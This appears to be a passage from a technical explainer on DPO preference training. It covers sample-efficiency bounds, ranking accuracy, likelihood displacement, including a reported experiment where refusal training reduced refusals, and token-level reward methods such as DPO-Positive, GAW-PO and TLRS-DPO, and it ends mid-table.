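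Their task has responses of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. A vector of $d$ features, $\psi$, describes each token in its context, and the true reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\, \mathbf{r}_{\text{sparse}}^{\top} \psi(a) + \beta\, \mathbf{e}_1^{\top} \psi(a,b)$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}_{\text{sparse}}$ has only $k$ non-zero entries, and $\mathbf{e}_1$ picks out the first feature of the second token. That feature depends on all the features of the first token through a vector $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dense}}$. A reward model receives the second token's feature as input, so it only has to learn $\mathbf{r}_{\text{sparse}}$ for the first token. A DPO policy has to generate the first token before the second exists, and the best first token depends partly on the value of what will follow. The policy therefore has to learn $\mathbf{r}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathbf{r}_{\text{dense}}$, which is not sparse. The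 word "in" acquired a non-zero advantage in the Everest example for the same reason.

Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the predicted reward differences on the training pairs. After $n$ comparisons, they obtain

$$\text{reward model: at most of order } \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least of order } \frac{d}{n}$$

up to constants and a term for the probability that the first bound fails. Because of the square root, the gap is much smaller than the ratio of $d$ to $k \log d$ suggests. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons, the two expressions are 0.07 and 0.5, a factor of about seven. At 100,000 they are 0.03 and 0.1, and at about 1.1 million they are equal. Beyond that, the bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model.

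The assumptions are restrictive. Both models are linear in the features and start with the correct parameters for the second token. Every response in the training data repeats one token, so each comparison is between responses such as $aa$ and $bb$. The features vary enough to identify all $d$ parameters, and $n$ is at least of order $d$. The reward model has to use an estimator that penalises non-zero parameters, which ordinary reward-model training does not do in this form. The lower bound for DPO also assumes the dense part is unknown. An estimator that could compute it from the features and penalise only departures from it would match the reward model's rate, by the lemma that Shi and colleagues use for the reward model.

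They also ran a check on real data, training GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for the better and the safer response. As the number of comparisons fell, a reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label, although every model fitted at least 85% of its training pairs. This supports the claim that DPO needs more data, but it does not test the explanation, because nobody knows how sparse those preferences are, and the safety of a response rarely depends on a single token.

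## What happens to the probabilities of the training pairs

The worked pair in the derivation showed that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. The loss can also fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. Researchers who tracked training pairs during DPO have often seen both.

### How many wrong rankings DPO reverses

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy is the share with a positive reward margin, which only requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to be higher under the policy than under the reference model. Ranking accuracy is stricter on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, because a small increase in this ratio can still leave the rejected response more probable.

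Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, with three random seeds for each model. They tracked whether the reference model and the current policy ranked each of 1,000 sampled training pairs correctly. In the Pythia run shown in most detail, fewer than 10% of the initially wrongly ranked pairs had changed order when the loss on held-out pairs was at its lowest, even though the loss on the wrongly ranked pairs was falling and their margins were growing. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the held-out loss had started to rise, by which point a developer would normally have stopped training.

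Chen and colleagues found that finished models do little better, with ranking accuracies below 60% for public preference-tuned models on several common datasets. On the validation data of AlpacaFarm, four 7-billion-parameter models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. Part of the reason is that chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response raises accuracy to 53% or 54%, still close to chance. At the exact optimum of their objective, the same models would rank 93% to 99% of pairs correctly at the median value of β. The four include models trained with RLHF, so low ranking accuracy is not unique to DPO.

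### The loss at which a ranking changes

A short theorem explains how the loss can fall so far without a change of order. Let $c$ be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected response:

$$c = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

The loss on the pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + c\right]\right)$$

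The policy ranks the pair correctly when the logarithm inside the brackets is zero or more. The loss falls as that logarithm rises, so the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ (Chen and colleagues, Theorem 4.1).

If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the chosen one, and β is 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.693 to below 0.127 before the policy makes the chosen response more probable. When the loss reaches 0.2, it has fallen by more than two thirds, but the policy still makes the rejected response about 137 times as probable as the chosen one.

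| Reference model's preference for the rejected response | Loss at which the ranking flips, β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 nats (the Everest pair) | 0.589 | 0.682 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.598 |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 0.313 |

A smaller β makes the threshold look easier to reach, but the policy has to shift by the same $c$ nats in either column.

The theorem also means that a wrong ranking is limited evidence of a local error. The log-probabilities of two independently written answers may differ by dozens of nats because of length and wording, and Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones. The model can still rank such a pair wrongly after it has stopped making the mistake that the annotator disliked. In a near-identical pair, the gap is small and comes mostly from the error and the text after it, so a change in ranking is stronger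 evidence about the error.

Kyunghyun Cho, who worked on the study with Chen, makes the stronger claim in a blog post, *Continued musing on DPO*, that DPO learns mainly from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly. He gives the reference model's log-ratio its own coefficient, γ, and replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once a pair meets its target. If γ is much larger than β, wrongly ranked pairs do start with zero loss. But ordinary DPO sets γ equal to β, and its logistic loss gives every pair the same weight of 0.5 at the start of training, so the imbalance Cho describes is absent at that point. He is right that nothing in the loss requires a wrongly ranked pair to change order.

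### Ranking accuracy and the quality of answers

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, because a model could classify the pairs very well and still write poorly. To see how ranking accuracy relates to quality, they had a GPT-4 judge compare 500 of Pythia's responses with the reference model's at several points in training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that enlarging the margins too far damages writing ability acquired in pretraining.

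The same split appeared at the lowest β in Liu and colleagues' sweep with Mistral 7B. So the number of rankings a DPO model reverses is not a reliable guide to whether it has improved. Chen and colleagues' controlled training runs all used one dataset, though the theorem holds for any dataset.

### When the chosen response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

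The effect can be very large. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF:

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 nats while the gap grew elevenfold. That run used a thousand epochs on 100 pairs, which no one would do for a product, but more ordinary runs show the same pattern. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia 410M, log-probability fell by 11.9 nats for chosen responses and 26.4 for rejected ones. *ACPO* (2026) describes a model for images and text in which the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then declined after about 1,000 steps. The two language models in these 2026 measurements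 are small and old, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current large models.

Displacement is also not universal. Yuan and colleagues trained two larger models on the Reddit summaries and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries in held-out pairs. Both tended to fall with Llama 3 8B but rise with Mistral 7B. Mistral therefore tended to give rejected summaries a higher probability than before training, which would be a separate failure if they contained unsafe content.

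### Near-identical pairs and DPO-Positive

An early explanation came from Pal and colleagues (2024), whose work Yuan and colleagues summarise. They saw chosen responses lose probability when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta h - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

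Here $h$ is the shift in log-odds, as before, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 5 nats, that of the rejected one has fallen by 25, and β is 0.1. Ordinary DPO gives a loss of 0.127. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5, the argument of σ becomes −3 and the loss is 3.05. The quickest way to reduce this loss is to raise the probability of the chosen response. Once that probability is back at its reference value, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

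The DPO-Positive penalty uses the total log-probability of the chosen response, so it doesn't distinguish between tokens whose probability fell and tokens whose probability didn't. If the chosen response contains a wrong date, the penalty discourages lowering the date's probability as much as any other token's.

### Entangled gradients

Pal and colleagues' observation is a special case of what Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Each response's change depends partly on the other's gradient, as their formulas for a small training step showed earlier. Invented values, with $c'$ for the size of the step, illustrate the possible outcomes:

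| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | $+2c'$ | $-7c'$ |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | $-c'$ | $-4c'$ |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | $+4c'$ | $+c'$ |

The margin grows in every row. The chosen response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls only if the inner product is smaller than both squared norms. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was the larger of the two, which favours the outcome in the middle row. DPO-Positive multiplies the weight on the chosen gradient. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is 11 while the penalty is active, so the inner product must be far larger to lower the chosen response's probability.

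When the two responses in a pair differ in one token, the effect of training on each token's probability depends on its position. Tokens before the difference keep the same probability because their contributions cancel. The correct token becomes more likely. The identical tokens after it become less likely in the chosen response, on the assumption, taken from Pal and colleagues, that the model already assigns them a higher probability after the correct token than after the wrong one. The total fall is therefore larger when the shared ending is longer.

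Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small by having it label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen one gained probability. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen answer lost probability, and it lost more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the two answers pointed in opposite directions at the word that differed and in nearly the same direction at some of the shared words. In both runs with shared endings, however, the measured inner products were small enough that, under the theory, the chosen answer should have gained probability. They suggest that their approximation for a single small step may be too loose.

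DPO can therefore correct an error while lowering the total log-probability of the chosen response. Suppose it raises the probability of the right year in the Everest answer from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 2.2 nats, and lowers the log-probability of each of 40 shared tokens after it by 0.2 nats. The chosen response loses 5.8 nats overall and would count as displaced, but the model now writes the right year nine times out of ten.

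### Displacement with a single token

Shared endings can't be the whole explanation, because displacement also occurs when each response is one token long. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model would say a given statement. After brief SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt at a time, with β = 0.1. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

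| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in chosen token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other spellings of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

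Training a model to output "No" rather than "Never" could thus make it output "Yes". This is because of how a network scores tokens. It summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden state, $h$, and scores each token $z$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with that token's fixed-length output vector, $W_z$. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so scores rise most for the tokens whose vectors are most closely aligned with that direction, whether or not those tokens appear in the pair.

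In an invented example, the output vectors are (1, 1) for "No", (1.2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation and the second represents being a plain short reply. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 1), so the negation components nearly cancel, leaving a small negative value. Moving the hidden state one unit along this difference raises the score of "No" by 0.8 and that of "Yes" by 1.2. Moving it five units, with the output vectors held fixed, multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by 7.4.

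This appears to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who prove that the chosen response gains probability when both responses are one token long. But their proof, like Razin and colleagues' proof of the same result, freezes the hidden state and trains only the output vectors. The gain is no longer guaranteed when training can also change the hidden state.

The worst shifts in this experiment did not last. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 the largest gain was 0.90 for "no" with a leading space. In Gemma, "No" itself had gained 0.84 by step 100. The figures in the table are low points during training, and the later gains are mostly harmless changes of spelling. A developer who stops early could still be left with a harmful shift, but the one-token result is weaker evidence of lasting damage than the table suggests.

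### Refusals that turn into compliance

Lasting damage did appear in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from each model to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and used another model to identify the refusals. They labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

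One pass of DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of similar ones, including the chosen response, and that probability moved to responses that complied. The drop occurred both when training used only pairs of refusals and when it used only pairs of non-refusals.

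The size of the drop depends on a high learning rate. Razin and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the largest rate that kept training stable and at least five times the best rates in the sweeps by Gorbatovski and colleagues. When Razin and colleagues paired human-labelled refusals with clear non-refusals, the chosen responses gained probability and refusals did not drop. Those runs used a lower rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$, though, so the clearer contrast may not be the only reason.

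### A score that predicts displacement

From their analysis Razin and colleagues derive a score for how similar a given model finds the two responses. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ for the same sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

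The score has the same form as the condition on entangled gradients, with hidden states in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training. The derivation has coefficients of both signs, which the score replaces with 1.

The simplification works well in practice. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by the score, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. In OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, training on higher-scoring groups always reduced the probability of their chosen responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring groups increased it. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the cause, did not predict displacement, so counting shared words is a poor guide for ordinary data. Their account of near-identical pairs could still hold, since such pairs are probably rare in UltraFeedback.

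In the refusal experiment, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but raised them less. Five per cent of this dataset is only about 18 pairs, so the filtered models trained far less than the others. This could explain why their refusal rates didn't drop, but not why they rose. Keeping more than 15% of the pairs made refusal rates drop again.

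### The argument that likelihoods should fall

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues reply that falling likelihoods are what the mathematics predicts. Average the implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

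The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In the earlier example with a terse and a polite answer, the reference probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, and the best policy's implicit rewards were −0.54 and 0.46. Their average under the reference model is −0.24, even though the policy is optimal.

This covers typical responses of the reference model, which need not be the chosen ones. However, it is common to fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, as the original DPO paper recommends. If that makes the chosen responses typical of the reference model, their average implicit reward must fall too. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries with and without this step. The implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses declined when they included it. When they skipped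 it, the average implicit reward had no clear trend, and that of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

The argument explains why a moderate fall after SFT is no sign of a fault, but it doesn't explain the rest of the evidence. Razin and colleagues repeated the one-token experiment on base models without SFT, and in Llama 3 8B the probability of "Sure" still fell from 0.99 to almost zero when the rejected token was "Yes". The identity also doesn't require the probability of a chosen response to fall when the reference model already favours it. If training raised such a token from 0.99 to 0.999, the average log-ratio would still be negative, because the alternatives would lose a much larger share of their probability.

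The identity also doesn't explain why, under the same model and dataset, pairs with high CHES scores lose probability and pairs with low scores gain it. It can't be used to predict whether the lost probability goes to another spelling of "No" or to "Yes". Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO may shift probability from all the data to responses outside it, which could lead to overfitting.

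### Pushing down a response that is already improbable

Another mechanism helps explain why chosen responses often gain probability at first and lose it later. Lowering one token's probability forces others to rise, and how the gain is divided among them depends on how probable the lowered token was. The table shows the effect of applying one step of the same size to the scores of four possible tokens, where the step only pushes the rejected token down.

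| Token | Rejected token already rare | Rejected token still common |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 → 0.680 | 0.360 → 0.509 |
| B | 0.300 → 0.252 | 0.180 → 0.212 |
| C | 0.099 → 0.068 | 0.060 → 0.063 |
| Rejected | 0.001 → 0.0002 | 0.400 → 0.216 |

When the rejected token is common, every other token gains probability. When it is rare, it has almost no probability left to redistribute, and the step moves probability from B and C to A, the most probable token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this squeezing effect to explain why the model's confidence in chosen responses decays as DPO continues and the rejected ones become rare. The Pythia 410M run in *Gradient-Gated DPO* is consistent with this explanation, since the log-probability of the model's most probable option rose by 5.85 nats while the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell.

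DPO also pushes the chosen token up, and at the same position this push is stronger than the downward push on the rejected token, as long as only the scores are changing. When the answers are worded differently, the two pushes act in different contexts, and shared parameters can carry the downward push from one context to the other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, accordingly attributes the problem to rejected responses that are too easy, not to preference training itself.

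Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, reproduced the rise and fall in a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. They attribute the fall to the gradient on the rejected response, which explodes as that response's probability approaches zero. This is true of the derivative with respect to the probability itself, but DPO acts on the parameters through log-probabilities. The gradients with respect to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are equal in size and shrink together, so the squeezing account is more convincing.

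The decline was milder when the network initially assigned a high probability to both the chosen and the rejected responses, as a model would to responses it had sampled itself. Yan and colleagues take this as an argument for training on a model's own outputs. The refusal experiment is a reason not to rely on this approach, because its pairs were sampled from the models being trained.

Removing suspicious pairs is the simplest precaution, but a crude version of it showed little general benefit in one test. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped every UltraFeedback pair whose responses differed in log-probability by at most 3 nats under the reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 24.1% to 23.9% for Mistral 7B Instruct and rose from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

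They then trained on the dropped pairs with another method, ComPO. It makes small random changes to the output layer, checks which ones raise the probability of the chosen responses and lower that of the rejected ones, and moves the weights in the direction those changes share. The win rates rose to 26.2% and 35.8%, although Mistral's score on another test, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.4% with ordinary DPO to 10.5%.

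These results suggest that pairs with small gaps contain useful information that the DPO loss extracts poorly. The filter would also have discarded the Everest pair, which has a gap of 2.2 nats and provides the clearest evidence in the data about the wrong year.

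## Reading the implicit reward token by token

Researchers check whether DPO corrected a particular word by looking at the trained model's per-token rewards. They run the policy and the reference model over the same text and compare the probabilities the two give each token. The calculation needs no extra labels and works on any text, including text that neither model would generate.

### A false salary and a false job level

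The most encouraging result comes from *From r to Q*, where Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview, in which the company offers 38k for an entry-level position. In a second version, they changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. They coloured every token in both versions by its reward. The two false details stood out, while the colours of the other words changed little.

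The training labels compared only whole summaries, so they never marked a specific salary or job level. The second error, "management", still stood out even though the context already contained the false 250k, and the words between the two errors had ordinary values. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO can combine what it learned from separate examples.

They call the evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. The display covers a few posts and uses colours instead of numbers. It doesn't show how many errors the reward misses or how many correct words it marks as errors.

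Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether such token values can guide text generation. Beam search keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. Under the token-level derivation, an optimal policy's most probable response is the one with the highest sum of reward and β times log-probability under the reference model, so beam search in effect searches over rewards. Keeping five partial summaries instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation.

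### A wrong number in a sorting question

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a less favourable example, using a held-out pair of responses from UltraFeedback. The task was to sort the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first number in the new list. The DPO model gave nearly the same reward to most tokens in both responses, and only slightly lower rewards to several wrong tokens, including a "13".

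The DPO loss adds up the token rewards with equal weight, but this doesn't force the rewards themselves to be equal. In the Everest example, the advantages of the right and wrong digits were 1.14 and −1.86, and the loss would add them with equal weight too. Jiang and colleagues attribute a flat display of token rewards to this equal weighting, but the display must have another explanation, such as data that don't isolate the errors.

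Their own method, DPO-BMC, changes both the data and the loss. First, a GPT-4 model rewrites the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide and changing only the undesirable parts. The rewritten response becomes the new chosen one, so the two responses in each pair share much of their text. The loss then multiplies the log-ratio of each token that differs between them by

$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; \delta\right)$$

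and leaves the shared tokens with a weight of 1. With δ = 3, the best value in their tests, a differing token counts between two and four times as much as a shared one, and most when the policy gives it a low probability.

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, DPO had an average reward margin of 0.54 and a reward accuracy of 72.19%, while DPO-BMC had a margin of 0.74 and an accuracy of 73.60%. Neither measure shows which tokens produced the margin. The downstream scores are more useful because Jiang and colleagues also tested each change separately. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Llama 2 7B on question answering and mathematics, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B.

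| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| Token weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Rewritten pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Both (DPO-BMC) | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

The rewritten pairs helped more than the token weights in every column. Another baseline weighted each token by a language model's score of how much the token improved or harmed the response. This barely changed the results for question answering (61.5) and mathematics (48.2). These results support the earlier argument that pairs with shared text make credit assignment easier, although GPT-4's rewriting also adds knowledge that the original pairs may have lacked.

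Jiang and colleagues also grouped adjacent tokens that differed within the rewritten pairs into spans and tracked their probabilities during training. The first token of a wrong span tended to have a low probability, while later tokens tended to have higher ones because they fit the mistake already made. A low reward on the first token of a false name, followed by ordinary rewards on the rest, may therefore locate the error correctly.

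### Planted and natural errors

The two displays differ in the model, the data and the origin of the error. The Pythia model learned from human comparisons of short summaries, and people probably often preferred a summary because it was faithful to the post. UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request, and GPT-4 scored its responses. With so few examples on each side, the choice of examples could also explain the contrast.

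The origin of the error matters for an arithmetical reason. Suppose training lowers the logit of a wrong token by 1, leaves all other logits unchanged, and β is 0.1. The reward that appears in the display depends on how probable the token was to begin with:

| Probability before | Probability after | Reward of the wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | −0.100 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.052 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.002 |

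The same change in the logit gives a reward almost sixty times as large for the rare token as for the nearly certain one. An offer of 250k is probably a rare continuation after a post about 38k, whereas a mistake the model makes regularly is by definition a probable one. Planted errors can therefore be easy to see in a display even when the model's own errors, which most need correcting, are almost invisible.

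Comparing the wrong token with the right one at the same position removes this distortion. In all three rows, the right token's reward is exactly 0.1 higher than the wrong one's, because the terms that normalise the probabilities cancel. A fair test would make this comparison for many errors, some planted and some produced by the model.

The display can also depend on which training checkpoint is used. In a separate experiment, *Se-DPO* compared the weights its method learned for each token early in training with those at the end. The top 20% of tokens overlapped by only 33.6%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. These weights are not plain DPO rewards, but the change in them is another reason not to rely on a single checkpoint.

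### GAW-PO: would penalising this token hurt the chosen response?

GAW-PO, the token-weighting method of Dutulescu and colleagues, fixes its weights before training begins, so it uses gradients instead of per-token rewards. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of a rejected token, $g_{\text{pair}}$ for that of the chosen response in the same pair and $g_{\text{all}}$ for the average over all chosen responses. The token's score and weight are then

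$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\; \langle g_t, g_{\text{all}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The loss multiplies each rejected token's log-ratio by $w_t$, which is small when $s_t$ is large and positive. The token with the strongest conflict gets at most 2.7 times the penalty of the most compatible one.

The weights often match a reader's judgement of where the errors are. In one rejected answer, which wrongly called two oxides strongly basic, the word "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. In another, the first tokens of an invented drug combination had high weights, while the tokens that completed the names had low ones. This matches the pattern Jiang and colleagues found within wrong spans. Again, these are selected examples.

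GAW-PO's average gain of 0.97 points over DPO, from 41.02 to 41.99, is uneven across benchmarks. It scored 4.4 points higher on BBH, which tests reasoning, and 3.5 points lower on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. The gain is also hard to interpret because GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ in this comparison, against $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for DPO. When both used $10^{-5}$, the two methods performed similarly at the larger values of β.

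DPO and GAW-PO differed most clearly at small β. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and collapsed at 0.002. GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82, at 0.002, which was higher than DPO's average at any β in the sweep. The learning rate may explain part of DPO's collapse, since DPO's best rates in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments were at least ten times lower.

Dutulescu and colleagues ran two useful controls at β = 0.002. One gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights. The other drew the weights at random.

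| Rejected-token weights | Average over 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 39.86 | 68.84 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 |
| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |

Uniform weights gave about three quarters of GAW-PO's gain over the starting model without distinguishing between tokens at all. A short calculation suggests why. Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and $w$ the uniform weight. The margin becomes

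$$\beta(\ell_w - w\,\ell_l) = w\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l) + (1-w)\beta\,\ell_w$$

The first term is an ordinary DPO margin with a smaller β. The second rises only if the chosen response becomes more probable than under the reference model, so it works against likelihood displacement. The remaining 2.1 points are evidence that choosing the right tokens also helps, but HumanEval+ accounts for more than half of them.

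The gradient calculation took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. It used a small set of added parameters because calculating the full gradient for every token would take too much compute. A developer can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data.

### TLRS-DPO: penalising tokens that stand out

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, use the log-ratios themselves during training. For each token of a rejected response, they take the log-ratio $\ell_t$ and turn it into a risk score, $r_t = g(\ell_t)$. The function $g$ can be ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or softplus, $\log(1 + e^{\ell_t})$, which is a smooth version of it. A token counts as high-risk if its score reaches a threshold:

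$$\tau = m + \kappa \cdot \operatorname{median}_t |r_t - m|, \qquad m = \operatorname{median}_t r_t$$

Here κ sets how far above the typical score a token must be. With Ω for the set of high-risk tokens, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TLRS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda\,\alpha_k}{|\Omega|} \sum_{t \in \Omega} r_t$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha_k$ increases it over the course of training.

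Ji and Wan report that their method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.8% with DPO to 73.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 58.3% to 67.5%. They call the AlpacaEval 2 gain of 10.6 relative, but it is a difference in percentage points. When they flipped 20% of the preference labels, the method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO.

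In a test on part of GSM8K, DPO scored 72.4%, the method without token scoring 75.1% and the full method 80.7%. Token scoring was associated with 5.6 of the 8.3 points gained over DPO. The average risk score fell from 0.41 to 0.25, but training penalises that score directly, so the drop is not independent evidence of fewer errors. In three examples shown, the scores were high on wrong numbers, a false attribution and unhealthy advice.

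The choice of $g$ matters for errors that DPO has left in place. Suppose training has lowered the log-probabilities of four tokens in a rejected response by 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 nats, while a fifth token, a wrong digit, still has its original probability. With ReLU, all five risk scores are zero and the digit gets no extra penalty. With softplus and κ = 3, the digit's score is 0.69 and the threshold is 0.59, so the method selects only the digit.

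The ReLU version can reverse an increase in a token's probability, but its penalty disappears once that probability returns to its reference value. When more than half of the rejected tokens have become less probable, the median and the threshold are both zero, so every token counts as high-risk. Ji and Wan allow either function, but only softplus would keep reducing the probability of an error that was common in the reference model.

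### Ranking pairs the model has not seen

A more systematic test is whether the reward of the whole response, the sum of its token rewards, ranks new pairs correctly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with separately trained reward models, using three language models and three training datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset was 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the separate reward model. On five other datasets, the implicit reward averaged 63.5% and the separate reward model 66.3%.

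This difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, starting from a model with an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 10.1%. The win rate rose to 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap and tested what causes it. They trained both kinds of reward on the same data, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average ranking accuracy.

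| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit reward | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
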